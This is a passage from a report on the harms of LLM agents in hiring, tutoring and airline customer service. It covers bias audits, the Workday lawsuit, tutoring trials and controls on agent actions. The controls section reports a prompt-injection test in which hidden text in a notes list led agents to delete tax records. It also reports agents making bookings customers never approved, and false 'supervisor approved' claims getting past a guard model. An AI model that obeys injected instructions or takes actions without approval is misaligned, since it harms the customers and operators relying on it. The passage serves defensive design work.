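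Results from India are similar on average. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from protected castes and tribes with other surnames, using 80 names per CV, and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. But individual scores sometimes differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar" and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy" for the same weakened CV, though both had scored 85 on the original. Another model showed a similar gap in the opposite direction. The researchers selected these cases after seeing the results, so the gaps may well be due to chance. Even so, applicants shouldn't be rejected by chance, and an average difference of zero can hide many arbitrary decisions that cancel out.

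Other work has found bias. Roy and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several LLMs scored candidates with female names higher, and those with Black male names lower, than others with comparable qualifications. The audits could differ because they used different models, CVs or question formats. Current models seem to respond less to names than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but an employer can't assume this holds for its own system. The audits also don't test other signals, such as employment gaps, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply to race or gender conveyed through dialect, photographs or explicit statements.

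### The four-fifths rule

An employer can also check its real decisions for adverse impact, which occurs when a selection process disadvantages a group. US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough test for this. The employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose the hospital's agent advances 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 120 of 1,000 from group B. The rates are 20% and 12%, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below the threshold. If group B had advanced at the same rate as group A, 80 more of its applicants would have reached the interview. With groups this large, such a difference is very unlikely to be chance. With ten applicants in each group, advancing two from group A and one from group B gives a ratio of 0.5, but the difference is a single decision and could easily be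 chance.

The ratio doesn't show the cause. Fewer people in group B may hold a licence that the job really requires, or many of them may have trained abroad and use a CV layout that the parser misreads. The hospital has to read the applicants' files to find out, because it should keep the requirement in the first case and fix the parser in the second.

A good ratio doesn't show that the agent chose the right people, either. An agent that drew 200 names at random from each group would have a ratio of 1.0 while rejecting most of the best nurses. Whether a gap passes the threshold also depends on the selection rates. A gap of three percentage points passes if the rates are 56% and 53%, a ratio of 0.95, but fails if they are 10% and 7%, a ratio of 0.7. Gaps as large as the ones Gao and colleagues measured could therefore pass at an employer that advances half its applicants.

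Pooling different jobs can hide a problem completely. In this invented example, the hospital hires both nurses and clerks:

| Post | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 160 of 400 (40%) | 192 of 800 (24%) | 0.6 |
| Clerk | 40 of 600 (6.7%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 0.6 |
| Both | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1.0 |

Group B does worse in each post, but most of its members applied for nursing, where the chances are better for everyone. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a similar warning from Stanford research that a tool can pass an overall bias audit and still systematically screen people out. The hospital should calculate the ratio for each post and each stage.

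### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a US lawsuit over screening software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday's platform rejected him more than 100 times. He and the plaintiffs who later joined him allege that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age or disability. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a group, even unintentionally.

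On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, summarise her decision:

- The claims under California's employment discrimination law may proceed, even for applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
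- Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable.
- One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, may argue that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery.
- A claim of discrimination against Asian Americans fell because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, and Lin also struck out a new theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

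At this stage, Lin considered only whether the plaintiffs could bring these claims. Whether the tools discriminated against anyone is still undecided.

Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it says that its tools look only at job qualifications, that it tests them rigorously, and that customers keep full control of hiring. The proxy claim partly undercuts the point about qualifications, since software can disadvantage people who have been ill without processing a diagnosis. Customer control is also a limited safeguard, because biased AI recommendations have altered recruiters' decisions in experiments.

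Since June, the dispute has been about whether applicants may sue as a group. They asked for class status in September. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three tools at issue. One compares a CV with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits a post, and a third finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday argues that two different companies built the tools, that they use different training data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs reply that the same screening design is used across customers, so one court can decide its effects for everyone.

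Both descriptions could be accurate. If two hospitals used the same scoring model with different cutoffs, a flaw in the scores would affect both but exclude a different number of people at each. Lin had not ruled on the group of 15,000 when Infobae published *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) on 12 November. She plans a hearing on class status in March 2027.

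None of these claims requires the tools to be LLMs. Many of Mobley's rejections probably came from older kinds of software, since he began looking for work around 2017 and filed his suit in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The case gives no evidence about how LLMs judge CVs, but its rulings on who is liable could also apply to a supplier of LLM agents.

### What audit and notice laws require

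Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge held on 1 June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's own bias tests, so the plaintiffs may not see it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, makes some bias-test results public. Employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace a person's decision must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year and publish a summary. They must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

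The audit reports selection or scoring ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, like those in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark. The law also doesn't require ratios for age or disability, so a published audit would not address the claims of Hughes or the 15,000 older applicants. An employer may decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters have enough say in the decision. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

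California has taken a different approach. Its civil rights rules of October 2025 make clear that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated decisions. They don't require an audit, but an employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, can count as evidence if someone sues. Employers have to keep the relevant records for four years. Separate privacy rules, due to apply to existing systems from January 2027, require larger businesses to tell applicants before they use such a system for a hiring decision. Applicants can also ask how it reached its result and, with exceptions, opt out. (The EU AI Act classes recruitment systems as high risk and imposes duties of its own.)

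The nurse with the misread CV would benefit more from an explanation of her own result than from a published audit. If the explanation includes the facts the agent based her score on, she can see that it credited her with two years of experience and send the hospital the correct dates. She would not learn of the error from a general notice that the hospital uses AI.

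## Tutoring agents: wrong teaching, lost practice and missed distress

A pupil sees everything a tutoring agent tells him, unlike a rejected applicant, who sees almost nothing of a hiring agent's work. But the pupil doesn't know the subject yet, so he may not recognise a wrong explanation. Some of the harm also appears only after he has stopped using the agent.

| Failure mode | When the harm shows | Who could notice |
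|---|---|---|
| The agent teaches something false | When the pupil next relies on it, perhaps months later | The pupil, if he checks his textbook, or a teacher who sees several pupils make the same odd mistake |
| It marks a right answer wrong | At once, if the pupil drops a correct method, though he will probably blame himself | A confident pupil who objects, or software that checks the answer separately |
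| It gives the answer and so removes the practice | In the first test without the agent | A teacher who compares practice marks with test marks |
| It misses a sign of distress or danger | Within hours, or long afterwards | A friend or adult who knows the pupil, or anyone who reads the chat |

### Wrong explanations and wrong marking

An LLM that can solve a problem may still make mistakes when it teaches, because it has to follow the pupil's working as well as its own. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT models up to o1-preview on college algebra. The models gave the correct final answer to 85.5% of the problems, but only 56.6% of their tutoring dialogues were entirely correct. Newer models probably solve such problems more reliably, but that alone would not make their tutoring correct.

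Errors were much rarer in a 2025 trial at five UK secondary schools, which the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. LearnLM is Google's model for teaching, here tuned from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Eedi is a maths practice platform. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before a pupil saw it. A later review of the drafts found no harmful content and five factual errors, about one in 720 messages.

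The true error rate may be higher, because the reviewers checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed and would have missed errors in drafts that tutors approved unchanged. LearnLM's task was also easier than most teaching, because its instructions included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The researchers acknowledge that the trial offers little evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where answers are more open to interpretation.

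In two of the five errors, the draft misstated the pupil's answer. One pupil had chosen "impossible" for the probability of an event, and LearnLM replied as if the choice had been "certain". An agent that misreads answers like this can reject a correct one. It can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 2x + 6 when the answer key gives 2(x + 3). Algebra software can check that the two are equal, which is safer than relying on the LLM. Eedi avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which the platform marks itself, but neither solution works for essays.

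### Practice with and without answers: the Bastani trial

Giving pupils the answer can harm their learning even when the answer is right. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and they then took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to practise with their books alone, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints.

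*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for both the plain chatbot and the hint tutor. The plain chatbot had to help with the problem and follow the pupil's instructions. The hint tutor's prompt contained the solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to each, all written by teachers. The tutor had to ask for the pupil's work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first, never give the full solution, and accept answers equivalent to the correct one.

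Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the classes without AI gives these results:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor with hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as those who used only textbooks. The hints therefore prevented most or all of the loss, but the trial does not show that pupils learned more with them than with textbooks alone.

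The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. Its errors could have misled pupils, but copying seems more likely to have harmed their learning. Most of the errors were in reasoning, and these lowered scores on the practice problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Pupils also mostly just asked the chatbot for the answer. Copying would be more rewarding with a newer model that is nearly always right, so pupils might do even better in practice but no better in the exam.

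The trial can't fully separate the effect of the hints from the effect of accuracy, because only the hint tutor had the teachers' solutions. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show what pupils remembered a week later.

### One equation, two kinds of help

Suppose a pupil has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. He multiplies only the first term in the bracket, writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, and gets x = 9. The correct answer is 17. He asks the agent for help.

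If the agent answers directly, it writes 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and then x = 17. Both lines are correct, but the student copies them without comparing them with his own work, and the software records a correct answer.

An agent that uses graded hints reveals a little more each time, and only if he is still stuck:

1. It asks to see his working.
2. It asks him to try x = 10 in both 3(x − 4) and 3x − 4. He gets 18 and 26, so the two expressions can't be the same.
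3. It asks him to write out x − 4 three times and add up the result.
4. It tells him that the 3 multiplies both terms, and leaves him to finish.

After the third hint, he finds that the sum is 3x − 12 and solves the rest himself. The agent then gives him a similar equation to solve without help. The software again records a correct answer to the original problem.

A week later, his test includes 4(x − 3) = 3x + 2. If he copied the solution, he probably still multiplies only the first term and answers 5. If he understood the hints, he writes 4x − 12 = 3x + 2 and gets 14. A teacher who sees the 5 can work out his mistake, but she could not have foreseen it from the record of the original problem.

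The hints depend on the agent identifying the student's mistake, which is why teachers' lists of common errors are so useful. The hints can also fail if he clicks through all four to reach the most helpful one. The extra equation partly guards against this, but he could solve it today and forget the method within the week.

### Why satisfaction and practice scores mislead

Pupils are poor judges of whether a tutor has helped them learn. In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the hint tutor wrongly thought it had helped them do better in the exam.

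An operator that changes its agent to raise pupils' ratings might make it worse, because a pupil who wants to finish his homework may prefer an agent that gives him the answer. Low ratings are still useful, since they can be a sign of frustration, and a pupil who gets too frustrated will stop working. Human tutors on Eedi edited LearnLM's drafts most often to keep its questions from going on too long.

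Success during practice can be just as misleading. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils in grades 6 to 8 who used NUMI, a maths practice platform. Some had an LLM tutor that guided them through their mistakes, while others saw only worked solutions. The researchers also required some pupils in each group to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

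Without the AI tutor, this rule raised the share of pupils who answered three questions in a row correctly on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference to their results in a test about a week later. Some pupils may have guessed, or got used to one type of question, without understanding the method.

The AI tutor also had almost no effect on the later test when pupils were free to move on. Among pupils who had to get three correct answers in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about three points higher on the material from the first exercise, a marginally significant difference. They worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, but needed fewer attempts after a mistake to reach a correct answer. An operator that counted completed questions would have ranked the AI tutor below the worked solutions.

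### Learning results from other trials

The trial on Eedi had 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly chose a human tutor or LearnLM with a human supervisor. Pupils in the comparison group received a hint written in advance. These are the estimated shares of correct answers after each kind of help:

| Help after a mistake | Same question again | First question of the next topic |
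|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the next topic, LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4), so it may have been no better than they were, though it clearly beat the pre-written hints. The pupils reached that topic on the same day, so this result can't show lasting learning. The LearnLM Team tested a model together with an experienced teacher, so a school that removed the teacher could get worse results.

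Results from universities are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI and given a GPT-4o account. On tests taken without AI, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The advantage lasted for students who mainly asked for explanations but disappeared for those who had AI write for them. This comparison is weak evidence because students chose how to use the tool, and only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten students, had it write for them.

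Fixed study time may help explain why these students did better than the Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot. Undergraduates who saved time on writing could spend it reading about the topic, and on average those with AI did. The undergraduates were also older than the pupils and had volunteered for the experiment.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters and found that they did better in supervised, in-person exams when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors for the GRE (a US test for admission to graduate school) and found statistically equivalent gains among 2,383 participants. One AI tutor matched the human tutors at a cost of half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the humans.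 But people preparing for the GRE have usually chosen to do so, and a pupil who only wants to finish his homework may use the same tutor very differently.

A stronger model may not improve learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. Both models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. But the Turkish trial used one model with two sets of instructions and got very different exam results, so a school should look at a tutor's instructions before it pays for a better model.

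### Missed signs of distress

A pupil may mention trouble at home to a maths tutor simply because its chat window is open. Instructions that keep the tutor focused on maths can then do harm. The Turkish hint tutor was not allowed to discuss anything outside the problem. LearnLM was instructed to respond to off-topic messages by acknowledging the pupil's concerns and steering back to the lesson. Its instructions included ready-made replies to rude pupils, some warning that the tutor would tell their teacher, but none for pupils in distress. In the trial, a human tutor read every conversation and could have stepped in. A school that used the same instructions without human tutors would lose that protection.

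*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 current chatbots respond to teenagers aged 13 to 17. An LLM played the teenagers in 32,555 conversations, based on scenarios written by clinicians. The study tested each chatbot without special instructions and with a prompt that gave the user's age range, put safety first and encouraged support from trusted people.

The prompt lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%. But the failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. A tutor may mostly see indirect signs, because a pupil doing homework has not set out to ask for help with emotional distress.

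With the prompt, the models' failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without it, they ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each scenario had several versions, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them, so these figures are not the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. Another LLM scored the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with clinicians' scores in cases where a criterion applied. No real teenagers took part, and the chatbots were general-purpose and had no tutoring instructions.

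The study also suggests that recognising a risk does not ensure an adequate reply. Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying. When this reasoning showed no sign that the model had identified the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When the model had identified the risk but had not planned all the necessary steps, 58% still failed, compared with 14% when it had planned them all. Models that deliberately skipped a step usually did so because the teenager had refused help. A service for schools should therefore use a separate check to alert an adult, so that the alert doesn't depend on the tutoring model's reply.

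Other studies also show why a single clear message is a poor test of how a model responds to distress. *K-Bench* (2026) argues that a model has to recognise and explore risk as a conversation develops. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the open model OLMo-2-32b seemed to withdraw from users as they disclosed more. A kind tone can also make a bad reply harder to notice. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a conversation in which Gemini suggested distractions without addressing the user's safety or referring them to help.

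*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimated each chatbot's potential harm by combining its failure rates with estimates of how many US adolescents use it and how severe each problem is. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the gap may come from ChatGPT's larger audience, so a school choosing a model needs the failure rates themselves.

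### What happens after an alert

Suppose a pupil writes something worrying at 11 p.m. on a Friday, and the service correctly flags it. If the alert goes to an inbox that staff next open at 8 a.m. on Monday, no adult sees it for 57 hours. The log would still show that the service detected the risk and sent the alert.

To avoid this, the school and the supplier need to agree on a procedure before launch. A reasonable one would be:

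1. The tutor pauses the lesson, tells the pupil how to reach a person immediately, and explains that it is alerting an adult at the school.
2. The service sends the flagged message, with the conversation around it, to a named and trained person. In England this would be the school's designated safeguarding lead.
3. If that person does not confirm receipt within a few minutes, the service contacts a deputy or an out-of-hours team.
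4. The person who responds speaks to the pupil, decides whether to involve parents, health services or the police, and records what they did.

Automatic messages to parents would be simpler, but they could endanger a pupil who has described abuse at home. Mock and colleagues account for this in their criteria, which rule out unsafe adults as people a chatbot can suggest. They also note that adolescents often fear that a disclosure will reach their parents. Telling pupils in advance who reads the alerts may lead some to write less, but a pupil who finds out only afterwards may stop confiding in anyone at the school.

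Some alerts will be false, for example when a pupil is writing about a death in a novel. The service should not lock the pupil out, whether or not the alert is real, because he would lose his lesson or, if he is in distress, the only conversation he has started about it.

Missed cases are much harder to count, because the service produces no alert for them. A small random sample of unflagged chats would probably contain no serious cases, and reading it would intrude on pupils' privacy. The school can learn more by having clinicians write test messages, including some that only hint at distress, and sending them through the whole system at different times of day. The school should count a test as passed only if a trained adult responds in time.

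## Confirmation steps and limits on what the agent can do

A refund or cancellation takes effect as soon as the agent calls the tool, so the customer has to agree before the call. The airline can enforce this confirmation step in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. Suppose the agent is about to cancel a booking and refund $380. In one version of the chat, the customer only wrote that she has to get out of Tuesday's flight. In the other, the agent asked whether she meant the Tuesday flight, and she answered "Yes, Tuesday".

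| Control | She has to get out of Tuesday's flight | She answers "Yes, Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the agent's instructions | The agent may ask first, or may cancel | The agent may ask first, or may cancel |
| Code that checks the call | Allows the cancellation | Allows the cancellation |
| A second model that reads the conversation | Should block it | Should block it, but may mistake her answer for approval |
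| Tools withheld until she says yes | The agent has no cancellation tool to call | The cancellation tool becomes available |

An agent cannot easily get around the last control, but a simple version of it can respond to the wrong "yes".

### A sentence in the instructions

A rule in the prompt leaves the refund tool available, so the agent can still call it if a customer is persistent enough.

Some developers try to safeguard a tool by adding a `confirm` field that the agent must set to true. The agent fills in this field itself, so it doesn't prove that anyone agreed. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested such a field with a tool that deletes notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a hidden instruction to delete some tax records too. Even when the hidden text did not mention the field, the models set it to true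 and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts. All five models were low-cost, and one never tried to delete the records.

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 open-source programs that connect LLMs to outside tools. By default, 32 had no approval step, including all 16 developer kits. Some toolmakers left out confirmation because they expected the connecting program to request it. An airline that builds its agent with one of these kits therefore has to add the approval step itself.

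### Code that checks the call

An argument-level guard is ordinary code that checks the tool's name and the values the agent has supplied just before the call runs. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may use a transfer tool but proposes an amount above the limit. For the refund agent, a guard can reject a refund of $3,800 on a $380 fare, a refund on someone else's booking, or a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The same call always gets the same result, regardless of what the customer tells the agent.

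However, code that checks only the call can't detect whether the customer agreed. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent proposes 100 valid cancellations, 90 after a clear yes and ten without agreement. The calls look the same, so the code either allows the ten that nobody approved or blocks the 90 that customers wanted. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that 29 of 43 requirements in the test airline's policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups.

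*Designing for Doubt* (2026) combines both kinds of check. When a user asks an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, code blocks the payment because two employees match the name and no reason was given. After the user specifies which Sarah, a second check of the conversation finds no explicit approval and blocks the payment again.

Checks written in code can also block too much. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that translates written policies into checks on tool calls. One draft rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that identify customers. The rule would have blocked every customer, but an automatic test caught the mistake.

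### A second model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang, Yu and Hwang built, pauses every state-changing action before it runs. A second LLM receives the proposed call, the conversation, the policy and a checklist that an LLM wrote in advance for that tool. The second LLM marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met, and allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what is missing, for example that the customer has not yet seen the refund amount. The agent can then ask the customer and try again.

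The researchers compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an argument-level guard, on the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. These are the shares of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts:

| Agent | No added control | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made Sonnet worse through false blocks. With it, Sonnet refused every forbidden change, but the number of permitted changes it got right every time fell from 13 of 26 to 5. ToolGuard's messages were also fixed error texts, so agents often retried blindly. (In a later paper, the same researchers write that ToolGuard can use the conversation, so its results may depend on the version.)

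PolicyGuard mostly helped agents refuse forbidden changes. With it, all three agents refused all 24 in every attempt, but only Sonnet improved on permitted changes, from 13 to 15. PolicyGuard would therefore mainly protect the airline's money and do much less for customers entitled to a change. The combined results for the three agents support an overall improvement, but several of the single-agent results could be due to chance.

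Two further tests suggest why the second model's check works. When the researchers removed the dialogue from its input, none of 104 runs completed a permitted change. A separate check also seems to help more than asking the agent to reconsider, since GPT 5.4's score rose only from 46% to 50% when it checked its own calls against the same policy and checklist.

The second model can still be fooled. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of forbidden changes it stopped every time fell from 24 to 21. It also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't catch an agent that promises a refund and never issues it.

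PolicyGuide, the later system by Kang and colleagues, intervenes earlier by giving the agent the policy's next step. An LLM converts the policy into a flow chart, and after each customer message a second model works out how far the conversation has got. This helps most when the order of steps matters. The share of telecom tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%, while the share for retail tasks hardly changed. Two of the researchers also wrote rules for the correct order of steps in telecom. The share of runs that had the right outcome and followed all these rules rose from 17.5% to 56.2%, so about 44% of runs still had the wrong outcome or broke a rule.

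PolicyGuide is a weaker barrier. It blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent can get through by repeating the call. If the second model crashes, the agent carries on without it. Kang and colleagues warn against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions. It also costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $40,000 a month at the invented airline's volume. PolicyGuard runs only when the agent proposes a change, which happens in far fewer conversations.

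### Tools withheld until the customer agrees

The airline can also keep the refund and cancellation tools from the agent until the customer has said yes. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents software that does this. In its airline test, a conversation is either "chatting" or "confirmed". In the "chatting" state, the software offers the model only tools that look things up. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" changes the state to "confirmed" and adds the tools that alter bookings. Any other customer message removes them. If the model calls a missing tool, the software rejects the call.

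Sikaroudi compared this agent with the standard one on the 50 airline tasks. He told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, for example by saying "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." They would say yes if it asked again, so an agent that did so could still complete every task.

| Model | Runs with an unapproved change, standard agent | Runs with an unapproved change, tools withheld | Tasks passed, standard agent | Tasks passed, tools withheld |
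|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 | 112 | 105 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 | 20 | 22 |

In one run with GPT-4.1, a customer wanted cheaper seats for her family and told the agent to just do it. The standard agent made a new booking she hadn't asked for. Most violations were less visible. In the first round with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unapproved change still earned full marks because the bookings ended up as the customers wanted.

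The differences in tasks passed may be due to chance. In 13 runs with Haiku, only the standard agent passed, and in 11 of these the restricted agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Before testing GPT-4.1, Sikaroudi therefore told the agent in its instructions not to transfer customers because of pushback, but to restate the change and ask again. The restricted agent then transferred fewer customers than the standard one. He changed the model at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the instructions alone.

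This is a small study by one author, who tested his own software on one kind of business. With Haiku, neither agent broke the rule when customers were cooperative, so the violation rates apply to customers who push back, and nobody knows how common they are at a real airline. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Sikaroudi counted a change as unapproved if the customer's last message contained no yes, and the software withholds the tools under the same condition, so it could hardly have scored anything else. The standard agent's failure rate is better evidence, and he partly checked it by reading the messages.

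The shared definition also hides a weakness. Both "Yes, but not that one" and "Yes, that's my email address" would unlock the tools, which would then work on any booking and for any amount they accept. If the agent then cancelled the wrong trip, neither the software nor the measure would detect the error. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use.

### What the customer should agree to

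A confirmation button works only if it is tied to one particular action. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the agent suggests an action, but separate software writes the confirmation from the proposed call and the current records. For the refund agent, the screen could show the flight, the date, the passengers, the $380 refund and the last digits of the card that will receive it. The buttons could read "Cancel this flight" and "Keep my flight", which are harder to misunderstand than "OK" and "Cancel". By phone, the system could read out the same details and ask the caller to press a key.

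Each approval allows the agent to take one action once, and only if the details haven't changed. If the fare difference rises from $80 to $120 while the customer is deciding, the software has to get her approval again. Limiting each approval to one use also helps prevent the double payment in the airline's worksheet, because an agent that repeats a refund after a timeout no longer has permission to make it.

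The confirmation screen must include consequences that are not part of the tool call. Wang and colleagues describe a customer who pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change. She may approve the payment without realising that she will lose the remaining $152. Their system asks her to approve the loss separately. When they removed this requirement, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 out of 150. In the main test, which covered three models and both airline and retail tasks, the full system reduced unsafe tasks from 75 to 8 out of 492. The customers were simulated, and LLMs made most of the safety judgements.

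If the agent asks the customer to approve each action separately, a single yes cannot cover actions she has not considered, but she may not see the overall result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that individually acceptable actions can together produce a result the user has forbidden. Suppose a customer wants a cheaper trip but must arrive by Friday. She approves a cancellation, accepts a voucher, and then learns that the only remaining flight before Friday costs more than the voucher is worth. The agent should have shown her the whole plan before she approved the first step. In one of Wang and colleagues' test cases, a customer had to pay $396 for an upgrade before a flight change would return $510. She accepted the charge after learning that she would end up $114 better off, and then approved each step separately.

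Asking users to confirm too many actions makes every confirmation less useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files, and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An airline customer confirming one refund has less of this problem than a programmer answering hundreds of prompts, provided the airline doesn't also ask her to confirm every lookup.

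### Matching limits to what can be undone

Confirmation doesn't help if the customer is a fraudster or the screen contains an error. The airline can limit the damage by capping what the agent may spend, delaying some actions and making others reversible. The right safeguard depends on how much of the action anyone can undo.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from calls that only read to disclosures that nobody can take back. They set three conditions for fully restoring the earlier state:

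- someone has saved that state in full
- whoever took the action can restore it without another person's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A cancelled booking meets the first condition if the airline keeps old records, but it fails the third once another customer buys the seat. Refunding the original passenger's fare would then compensate her but not undo the cancellation, because she may still miss a wedding.

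In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring an old copy erased changes that others had made since. The same could happen at the airline if the agent moved a trip to the wrong day, the customer's husband added a suitcase on the website, and staff then restored the whole earlier booking. The airline would have no record of the suitcase when he arrived at the airport.

Their classification is still a draft. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. An airline that relied on such labels would probably be too optimistic, so it should make its own list for its own tools. It might begin like this (all invented):

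| Action | What undoing it would take | Limits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a seat | Moving her back, if the old seat is still free | The airline holds the old seat for ten minutes and offers an undo button |
| Cancel a trip | Rebooking her, if the flight is not full | She approves the exact loss on a button, and the airline holds the seat for an hour |
| Refund a fare | Asking for the money back, which she may have spent | A cap on the amount, and an hour's delay before payment |
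| Send an itinerary to a new address | Impossible once someone has read it | The airline verifies the address first |

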